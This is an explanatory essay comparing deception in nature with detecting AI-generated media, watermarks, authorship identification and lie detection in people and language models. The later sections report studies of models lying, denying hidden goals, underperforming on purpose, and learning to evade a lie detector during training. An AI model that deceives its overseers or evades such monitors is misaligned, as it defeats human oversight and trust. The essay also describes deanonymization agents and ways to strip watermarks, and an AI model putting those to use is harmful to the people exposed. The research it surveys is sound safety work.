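Some butterflies are toxic and have bright patterns that birds learn to avoid. Harmless species can gain protection by evolving the same patterns, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 3 from attacking a toxic one. The bird benefits on average from attacking if more than 75% of the butterflies with that pattern are harmless, so mimics lose their advantage when they become too common.

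This can stop mimicry from spreading through a whole species. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (2026) notes that mimics and non-mimics of the same species can coexist once both do equally well.

Field counts fit this account. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports a survey of about 15,000 butterflies, including 1,405 toxic ones in three groups with shared warning patterns and only 61 harmless mimics. At that ratio, a bird would have little reason to test butterflies with these patterns. But the mimics could be rare for other reasons, such as a shortage of the plants their caterpillars eat.

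Protection may depend on the number of toxic prey rather than their ratio to mimics. It did in the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, where adding mimics often did no harm. Earlier experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics also meant removing toxic prey. On either view, mimics are less safe when the dangerous species declines, so hoverflies would suffer if there were fewer wasps.

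### How these contests turn out

Hosts sometimes escape parasitism. The rattling cisticola lays fairly varied eggs and is fairly good at telling foreign eggs from its own, and 211 breeding records from the Zambian site include no cuckoo finch eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host that won, although it may also have thrown out some cuckoo finch eggs before anyone saw them. Escape is more likely when parasites have easier hosts to turn to.

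Parasites can also win without much skill. Dunnocks lay plain blue eggs, yet they accept the cuckoo's spotted brown ones. Davies considers two explanations. Such hosts may have met the parasite too recently to evolve a defense, which fits the finding that old hosts of cowbirds, a group of American brood parasites, reject more eggs than new hosts do. Or rejecting eggs may harm them more than it helps. Some parasites may even enforce acceptance by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs.

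Cycles are possible when successful deception depends on a close match. A rare type of host egg is safe until it becomes common. Parasites that copy it then do well, and another rare type gains the advantage. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* notes that models can produce either cycles or a stable mix, depending on how the birds inherit egg patterns and what other pressures act on them. The Zambian eggs have clearly changed, but forty years is too short to show whether old types will return.

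When both sides improve, the rate of deception stays the same only if each can counter the other's latest change. In the model behind *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023), hosts evolved stricter standards for accepting eggs when they learned more, and parasites evolved better copies of the hosts' eggs. The rate can shift if one side has little reason to respond, perhaps because its enemy is rare, or if responding would do it more harm than good. It can also shift when one side develops a new kind of defense, as the zitting cisticola seems to have done.

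Deception that fails at one stage may succeed at another. Common cuckoos look like sparrowhawks, which discourages small birds from attacking them. Female cuckoo finches look like harmless weavers, so prinias may not recognize the threat.

Many hosts that reject odd eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick six times their own weight. Arnon Lotem suggested a reason in 1993. A host can learn to recognize its own eggs because they are usually in the nest alongside the cuckoo's. But the cuckoo chick ends up alone in the nest, so a host that learned from its first brood might learn to recognize the cuckoo as its own and reject its real young from then on.

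Some Australian hosts of cuckoos reject the chicks. These hosts build dark, domed nests in which the shining bronze-cuckoo's dark eggs are hard to see, and researchers have found little egg rejection among them. In 2003 Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported that superb fairy-wrens abandon about 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks. Bronze-cuckoo chicks have evolved to look like their hosts' chicks, and in 2024 Langmore's group found that cuckoos using different hosts were becoming genetically distinct.

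## Can detectors keep up with machine-made text, images and voices?

Generative AI produces text, pictures, video and speech that resemble human work, and detectors are designed to tell the two apart. People often call a convincing fake image, video or recording a deepfake. The contest resembles the one between cuckoo finches and prinias, but companies release new generators every few months, much faster than the birds evolve.

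### How detectors work

Generators leave small traces in their output, which researchers call artifacts. Many image generators, for example, enlarge a coarse picture as they work, which makes neighboring pixels depend on each other in ways that a camera's pixels don't. Developers don't have to know the traces in advance, because a program can learn what separates real images from generated ones by training on thousands of examples. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe MAFDNet, a detector that uses filters to bring out fine texture and small color differences, and separately measures the strength of the image's coarse and fine patterns in each direction.

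Machine-written text has statistical regularities because a language model picks each word at random from a list of candidates, picking probable words more often. DetectGPT, a method described in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), makes small changes to a passage and uses a language model to calculate how probable each version is. Almost any change makes a machine-written passage less probable, because the model had already picked words it rated as probable. Other text detectors learn from examples, as image detectors do.

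A developer can also watermark its generator's output to make it easy to recognize. In a scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each word, and the model favors green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A passage with 150 almost certainly came from the model, although a reader would notice nothing odd.

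Signed provenance records mark genuine files rather than fake ones, a little as a prinia marks its own eggs. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how it made a file. Anyone can then check whether the file or the record has been altered since. The signature doesn't prove that the scene in front of the camera was real, and it offers little protection if attackers can break the signature scheme. Most genuine files have no record, so a missing one is weak evidence that a file is fake. If every camera signed its pictures, a missing record would look suspicious, as silence does in Milgrom's argument about disclosure.

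### A ceiling on detection

How well could the best possible detector do? The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output. For any yes-or-no test of a text, compare the chance that a machine's text passes with the chance that a person's does. TV is the largest gap that any test can produce:

TV = max<sub>*E*</sub> |P<sub>machine</sub>(*E*) − P<sub>human</sub>(*E*)|,

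where *E* is the event that a text passes the test. If 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and no other test separates them better, TV is 0.2.

A detector that flags a share *x* of human texts can therefore flag at most *x* + TV of machine texts. The AUROC is the area under the curve of the second share plotted against the first. Even for the best detector, this area leaves out a triangle whose two short sides are 1 − TV, so

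AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text limits how well any detector can tell them apart. A TV of 0.2 caps the AUROC at 0.68. A school can't catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students unless the TV is at least 0.89.

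Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will write more like people, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will fall and detection will get harder. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, came closer to human web text than smaller ones did, but to make the measurement feasible they had to sort the model's vocabulary into five groups and ignore differences within each group. Developers now train models to be helpful and pleasant to read as well as to imitate people, so a more capable model won't necessarily have a lower TV.

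### Why many samples help

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that an observer often has more than one text. Suppose 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's posts have some feature, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1, which caps the AUROC for a single post at about 0.6. But an observer can count how many of an account's posts have the feature and call it a bot if more than half do. (A coin toss settles ties.)

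| Posts examined | Accounts the observer classifies correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Both results are correct. The bound also applies to batches of posts, but the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. The number of posts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single posts, so a detector with enough posts can find any difference that remains.

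If the bot's developer cut the difference from 0.1 to 0.01, the observer would need about 40,000 posts to be right 98% of the time. The posts also have to be reasonably independent, and the observer has to know what to count. A teacher with one essay can't collect 399 more, although a long essay contains more evidence than a short one.

### What watermarks can guarantee

A watermark can bring the total variation distance (TV) close to 1 for whoever holds its secret key, while nobody else can detect it. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed how to build such a watermark for language models. A model normally uses random numbers to pick its words. The watermark replaces them with numbers generated from the key, which look random to anyone who doesn't have it. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no feasible test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original without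 the key, but the developer can use the key to recognize the model's text.

Watermarking works only when the model has a real choice of what to write. A model that answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France has no room for a hidden pattern. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) therefore requires the text to have enough entropy, or unpredictability. It also calls a watermark sound if its detector almost never flags text that someone wrote without the key.

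The first undetectable watermarks were fragile. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), Christ and Gunn partly solved this problem with codes that look random but still work after some of their symbols change. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that beyond an exact level of corruption, no decoder can reliably recover such a mark, however much computing power it has. For example, a mark made of bits becomes pure noise if each bit has a one-half chance of having changed, which leaves nothing to recover.

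Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions about what an adversary can do, a determined one can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who don't try to remove them. Sadasivan and colleagues add that every major generator would need a watermark, since a deceiver could otherwise choose one that lacks it.

A durable watermark is also easier to forge. If the mark survives small edits, someone could change a few words of a harmless marked text to make it offensive, then blame the developer. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), the few earlier undetectable schemes that prevented forgery were not robust to edits.

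### Images, video and voices from new generators

Detectors of fake images, audio and video do much worse on new fakes than on those in their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On this material, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors was lower than in earlier tests by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, enough to take a detector from a near-perfect score to roughly guessing.

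Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used better training settings to raise the accuracy of a simple open-source detector from 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial system's 82%. But in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested on over 500,000 fake images had an AUROC above 0.6.

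The newest image test is even harder. Ding and colleagues gathered 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and the same number of real images with similar subjects. They ran 15 published detectors as released. Most scored around 50%, the best reached 55%, and three missed at least 99.8% of the fakes.

Ding and colleagues then trained the detectors on 5% of the new images and tested them on the rest. Several scored above 80%, and MAFDNet reached 88.5%. The new images therefore do contain traces, but the older detectors had learned the wrong ones. On two other recent collections, the retrained MAFDNet scored only 68% and 70%. Even on its own collection, it flagged about 10% of real images. At that rate, if 1% of the pictures on a website were fake, only 8% of the pictures it flagged would be fake.

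Videos show the same pattern. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 silent five-second clips of a person speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. The detectors, all trained on a collection of face manipulations from 2019, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70. One that had scored 0.94 on an earlier test scored 0.50. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its average across all the generators from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average to 0.72.

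Shykula and colleagues also showed clips to about 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. The participants recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They called fake clips fake about twice as often as they called real clips fake, so Shykula and colleagues are a little harsh in describing 52.6% as near chance. The participants' success varied greatly with the generator.

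| Source of the clip | How often people called it fake | AUROC of the best detector overall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.67 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 0.88 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.77 |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 0.82 |
| Real video | 24.0% | |

People could not tell the LTX clips from real video, while the detector did fairly well on them. The detector did worse on the Grok clips, which people found easiest to spot. So a person and a detector working together might catch more fakes than either alone.

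The best figure for how well people detect synthetic voices comes from a 2023 study. Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Synthetic voices have improved since then.

### Text detectors have gained ground

Detectors have kept up better with text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose language models given only a text and a short prompt. (One coauthor works for Pangram's developer.) On 36,427 documents, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Among 9,687 documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

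These results imply, by Sadasivan's inequality, that the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts in this collection was at least about 0.97. His bound still holds, but the expectation that TV would shrink has so far been wrong for ordinary AI writing. Language models also quickly got better at judging authorship. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 judged who had written the words with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 from 2025 with 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 with 94%.

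Fable 5.2 could also identify which company's model had written a text. It was right for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. It attributed most texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer of training on Claude's output, which could explain the shared style.

The low false alarm rate needs some caution. In 812 news articles that were newer than all the models and that Pangram had judged human, Gemini flagged 0.5% as AI-written. Nobody knows who wrote them, so some of the flags may be correct. Texts that a person wrote and an AI then edited were the hardest. The best models missed the AI's part in about a fifth of them, though some of the edits were very light. These tests also provide little evidence of how well detectors would work against a writer who trains a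 model to pass as human.

### Naming an anonymous author

An observer may want to identify a text's author, as well as determine whether a person wrote it. Analysts have long identified authors by habits such as punctuation and the use of common words. Language models can also use the text's subject as a clue, and they can do in minutes what might take an investigator hours.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), using accounts whose owners they already knew. They removed names and links, had a model summarize what each account revealed about its owner, searched for similar profiles, and had stronger models compare the best candidates. They also tried AI agents that searched the web on their own. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the people it correctly identifies.

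| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifies 338 users of the forum Hacker News | 67% | 90% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Match older and newer halves of Reddit accounts, a year apart | About 33% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums by their opinions of films | 2.8% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn task, an older statistical method had a recall of 0.1% at the same precision. The agent cost $1 to $4 per person. It also correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some personal details removed, and misidentified 2 others.

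The Hacker News results probably overstate the danger to careful people, because these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. Increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 protected them surprisingly little, lowering recall at 90% precision only from 68% to 55%.

Desai and colleagues gave the models only a single text, with no web access. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. When it received a list of possible reviewers for 2,000 of the reviews, its accuracy rose to 76%.

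Fable also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. On the recently published texts, which included the comments, Fable reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who acted only on these answers would correctly identify who wrote about 22% of the texts and name the wrong person for about 3%.

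### Letting a model rewrite the text

An obvious defense against being identified is to have an AI rewrite a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of various texts while keeping their meaning. Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors then fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews. On research papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's content gives strong clues about who wrote it.

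Rewriting each post separately has a further weakness, because posts that look harmless individually can identify their author when combined. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) address this problem in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, citing an earlier experiment on unaltered Reddit comments. An attacker who had one comment could place its author among the top eight suspects only 2% of the time. With 16 comments, the figure was 93%.

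Ma and colleagues' system writes several versions of each post and picks a set that resembles other people's writing and varies from post to post. In their tests, this hid the link between accounts better than rewriting each post separately, especially when the attacker had many posts. But those attackers compared writing style, while Lermen's system relied mainly on facts such as jobs and interests. To evade that system, a writer would also have to change or leave out those facts.

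A model can also leave false signs of who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and forum. For 45% of the 166 users it knew well and could already recognize, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool a person or a different model, but in principle a hider could use the same knowledge to make someone else look responsible.

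### Why people are easier to track than generators

Unlike prinia eggs, real photographs don't change to become harder to imitate, so an image generator that gets closer to them usually keeps its gains. Detectors have to find new traces in each generation of fakes, and a viewer may have only one clip to judge. Machine-written text has remained easy to detect because most developers aim for useful text and have little reason to remove the patterns that give it away. If they began training models to write text indistinguishable from human writing, it could become harder to detect.

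A person who wants to stay anonymous has a harder task. Their old posts under a real name are already in other people's databases and in models' training data, and later improvements in hiding can't change them. Each new post adds evidence, and a few clues together can single out one person, as they did with card purchases. Better models can extract more clues from the same posts.

People who have written little are still fairly safe from being identified by their writing. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there. For accounts the model rated as only slightly familiar, its success rate rose from 8% to 38% when it had more time to reason.

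## How accurately can people and machines detect lies?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people can tell whether a speaker believes what they are saying. In a typical experiment, some volunteers tell the truth and others lie, often on video, and a second group guesses who is lying.

### Why people do little better than a coin

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and others whose work involves catching liars did no better.

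These judges typically heard a stranger speak for less than a minute. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the speaker, so the 54% is the accuracy of unaided first impressions.

Psychologists have suggested that people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs away. The first explanation seems plausible because people have mistaken ideas about lying. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 named averted eyes more often than any other sign of a liar, although liars don't reliably look away.

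*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) separated the two explanations by splitting accuracy into three factors. It measured accuracy as the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, where 1 would be perfect.

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

A speaker's observable behavior predicts whether they are lying with a correlation of 0.36, and it predicts judges' verdicts with a correlation of 0.63. The two sets of predictions correlate at 0.93. Even judges who used every sign perfectly would reach only 0.36, whereas in studies of other kinds of judgment, the available signs predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

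The figure of 0.93 means that people mostly use the right signs, regardless of what they say in surveys. Their verdicts depend only weakly on eye contact, and they rightly tend to distrust accounts with few details. Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 from the other three figures by assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. Without that assumption, it could be between 0.73 and 0.86, which would leave judges a little more room to improve.

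Most volunteers in these experiments also have little to lose, and a murderer under interrogation might show more signs of lying. But Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and innocent suspects want to be believed too.

### Better questions and better facts

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. This default is usually sensible. If 5 of every 100 statements are lies, someone who believes everything is right 95 times, while someone who judges each statement as accurately as people do in the experiments catches about two of the lies but doubts 37 honest statements.

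People mostly discover lies by means other than watching how the liar behaves. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had found out about a recent lie. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on the liar's behavior at the time.

Judges do much better when they have facts to compare with a story. In experiments that J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw published in 2010, judges with relevant background information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for those without it.

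Interviewers can also make liars easier to catch by withholding evidence at first. Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a stolen briefcase. If they tell him immediately, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for having touched it. If they first ask what he did that day, he may deny having been near the briefcase, contradicting evidence he doesn't know about. Hartwig and colleagues taught this technique to Swedish police trainees in 2006. The trainees judged 85% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained colleagues.

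Other interviewers make lying more mentally demanding, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an average accuracy of 71% for this approach and 56% for standard interviews. These methods work by producing better evidence, so the interviewer doesn't need to be better at reading faces.

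### The polygraph and the ten spies

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating, while someone answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection." Screening employees is harder because the examiner has to ask vague questions about a whole career.

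To illustrate the problem, the committee used an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index (equivalent to the AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports for screening.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

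Doctors sometimes accept a screening test with many false alarms because they can follow it with a more accurate one. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. Real spies may also learn to control their responses. The committee concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

It expected further work on the polygraph to bring only modest improvements, because honest people who are afraid or anxious can show the same responses as liars. It thought screening might still deter some spies and prompt others to confess. Those benefits depend on employees believing that the test works, so investigators who use the polygraph are partly bluffing.

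### Machines that judge people

Computers can combine far more clues than a person can. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies from text and found that 3,653 models averaged 74.4% accuracy when half the statements were lies. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues suggest that text-based lie detection has an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%.

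Newer methods have not raised accuracy so far. After adjusting for other differences between studies, large language models scored 79%, slightly below simple statistical methods at 80%, but only 12 reports used large language models. Accuracy also depended heavily on the data, with models scoring about 62% on laboratory experiments and 81% on online ones. Researchers could verify which statements were true in only 12% of reports, and only 24% of the models were tested on data from a separate source. The 74% average from these studies is therefore a rough guide to how accurate a detector would be in a police station.

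Lie-detection models often do much worse when the topic changes. *Domain-independent deception* describes models trained on one of five subjects, such as fake reviews, job scams or political statements, and tested on the others. In eight pairings of training and test subjects, they did worse than a coin flip. A model that has learned to recognize fake hotel reviews may have learned nothing about lying in general.

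Many real lies are also mostly true. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), researchers trained models on accounts that contained a few false details. The best model reached 64% accuracy, and an existing deception model not trained on these accounts reached 56%. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) used arguments from writers who believed their position and from writers who didn't. Detectors that had done well elsewhere fell to near chance, and larger language models still tended to label almost everything truthful.

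Adding faces and voices doesn't reliably help. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 18 teams trained detectors on recordings from courtrooms, laboratories and a television game, then tested them on other recordings. The winning detector was right 71% of the time. It turned facial measurements into written descriptions and used a language model to interpret them. The next two detectors scored 58% and 57%, and their other scores suggest that they gave nearly every clip the same label.

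General-purpose AI has not done much better than people either. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged human speakers. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far weaker than today's models, so we can infer little from this result about what current AI could do.

Liars can use AI to make their lies harder to detect. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 262 invented personal stories to sound truthful. People could no longer tell the stories from true ones when the model tailored them to human judges, and the accuracy of lie-detection software fell to 51% when the model tailored them to the software.

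### Looking inside a language model

Developers can record everything that happens inside a language model, an advantage investigators don't have with human suspects. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer before choosing each word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags a lie if the total passes a threshold. Researchers find the weights from examples in which they know whether the model lied.

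In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected the mistake, the probe caught 73% of lies.

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built a broader test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. It contains about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven sets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Some models lied because a prompt told them to, and others because researchers had trained them to. According to Cooney and colleagues, two leading types of detector did little better than chance in many of these settings.

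Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then compared the two kinds of lie. For the first, they told 31 models to lie about trivia that the models otherwise answered correctly. For the second, they trained 13 models to hide something. One of these treated its user as a woman when it translated her words into French, using feminine endings, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

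The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies | AUROC on trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

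*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced the last method and had reported that it also worked on models trained to lie. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its failure was due to a badly placed threshold. A separate AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

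When models were told to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. This favors modeling over concealment, although nobody had told these models to evade the detectors.

### Lies that were missing from the training data

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained their probes on much more varied data. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which contained a falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods contradicted well-known facts or something earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, a kind of lie absent from the training conversations.

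This test compared false denials of a goal that a model had with honest denials of goals that a model didn't have. The same denial can be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so someone who sees only the words has to guess. The probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

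A much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no." A model that has lied may still answer "yes," but give "no" a higher probability than it would after a truthful answer. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. So the extra evidence was real, but much of it was available without reading the activations.

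A probe can find only what a model represents at that moment, so two of the failures may not be failures of detection. One model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. The model that did badly at mathematics may have had the same problem, because the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its hidden behavior.

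### Weak evidence and weak judges

A detector can fail because the evidence doesn't distinguish lies from truth, as when a lying model and an honest one deny a goal in identical words. It can also fail because it uses the evidence badly. For example, if the two models' activations differ and a probe misses the difference, a better probe can find it.

One way to tell these cases apart is to train a new judge on the kind of lie that the old one missed. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with a small Llama model in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.61 at detecting when the model deliberately underperformed on a test. A probe trained on that behavior reached 0.87 with the same kind of activations, so the activations contained evidence that the first probe had missed.

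The hard part was choosing which patterns in the activations to use. Yoo and Skapars found that a probe trained on the original examples could reach an AUROC of 0.83 using only about 14 well-chosen patterns, but choosing them required examples of the new lie. When an AI chose patterns without such examples, the AUROC was only 0.66.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes meant to read the true answer from a model's activations. Probes trained only on honest behavior had an AUROC near 0 when the model lied, which means they ranked almost every pair backward, and reversing their scores would have ranked almost every pair correctly. These probes had probably learned to read the answer the model gives, which is the same as the true answer when the model is honest. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive behavior had an AUROC of 1.000.

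The same test is less encouraging for people's lies. Models trained on mostly true accounts still reached only 64% on such accounts. A better model might find more in the text, but Hartwig and Bond's 0.36 suggests there isn't much to find in a short statement from a stranger. Bank records, witnesses and well-planned questions help because they add evidence.

Researchers also need to know which statements are lies, and this is harder to establish for AIs than for people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to play a liar may only be acting, and that some prompts seem to change what a model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so automatically, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that does not flag such cases may be correct, and one that does flag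 them may still miss a model that deceives on purpose.

Developers may also remove the signs of lying that a detector relies on by training a model against it. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave showed in 2025 that using a lie detector during training can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector. With one training method, some models deceived more than 85% of the time, but the same method produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies. A weak detector can therefore do more harm in training than in checking a finished model, because training gives the model many chances to learn which lies the detector misses.

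## What happens when AI agents hide, seek and lie against each other?

When Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector, only the model changed. In other experiments both sides learn, and researchers can replay the contest millions of times. The best-known example is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

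Two teams of one to three simulated agents play in an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each time step after that, the hiders gain a point if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score.

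Nothing in the scoring mentions boxes or ramps. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions more likely if they led to points. One neural network controlled all the agents, so neither side was more capable overall. These strategies appeared in turn:

| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
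| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort out of boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box, then ride the box to the fort |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box and ramp before building |

Competition produced these skills because each side's success gave the other a new problem to solve. Once the hiders had forts, chasing them earned nothing, so a seeker that happened to climb a ramp gained a lot and learned to do it again. It then became worthwhile for the hiders to lock up the ramps. Dawkins and Krebs described the same process in animals.

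Which side won at each stage depended on the simulation's physics. Seekers could ride boxes only because an agent could push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps, and with more realistic physics it might have. Locking everything didn't end the contest either, because one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' average score kept falling.

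Changing the rules changed the outcomes. In a simpler arena where agents couldn't lock ramps, the hiders dragged the ramp into their room. When the researchers removed the walls and reduced the random variation between games, only two stages appeared. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in. So equally capable agents can keep finding counters to each other, but the final score reflects the boxes and preparation time more than hiding in general.

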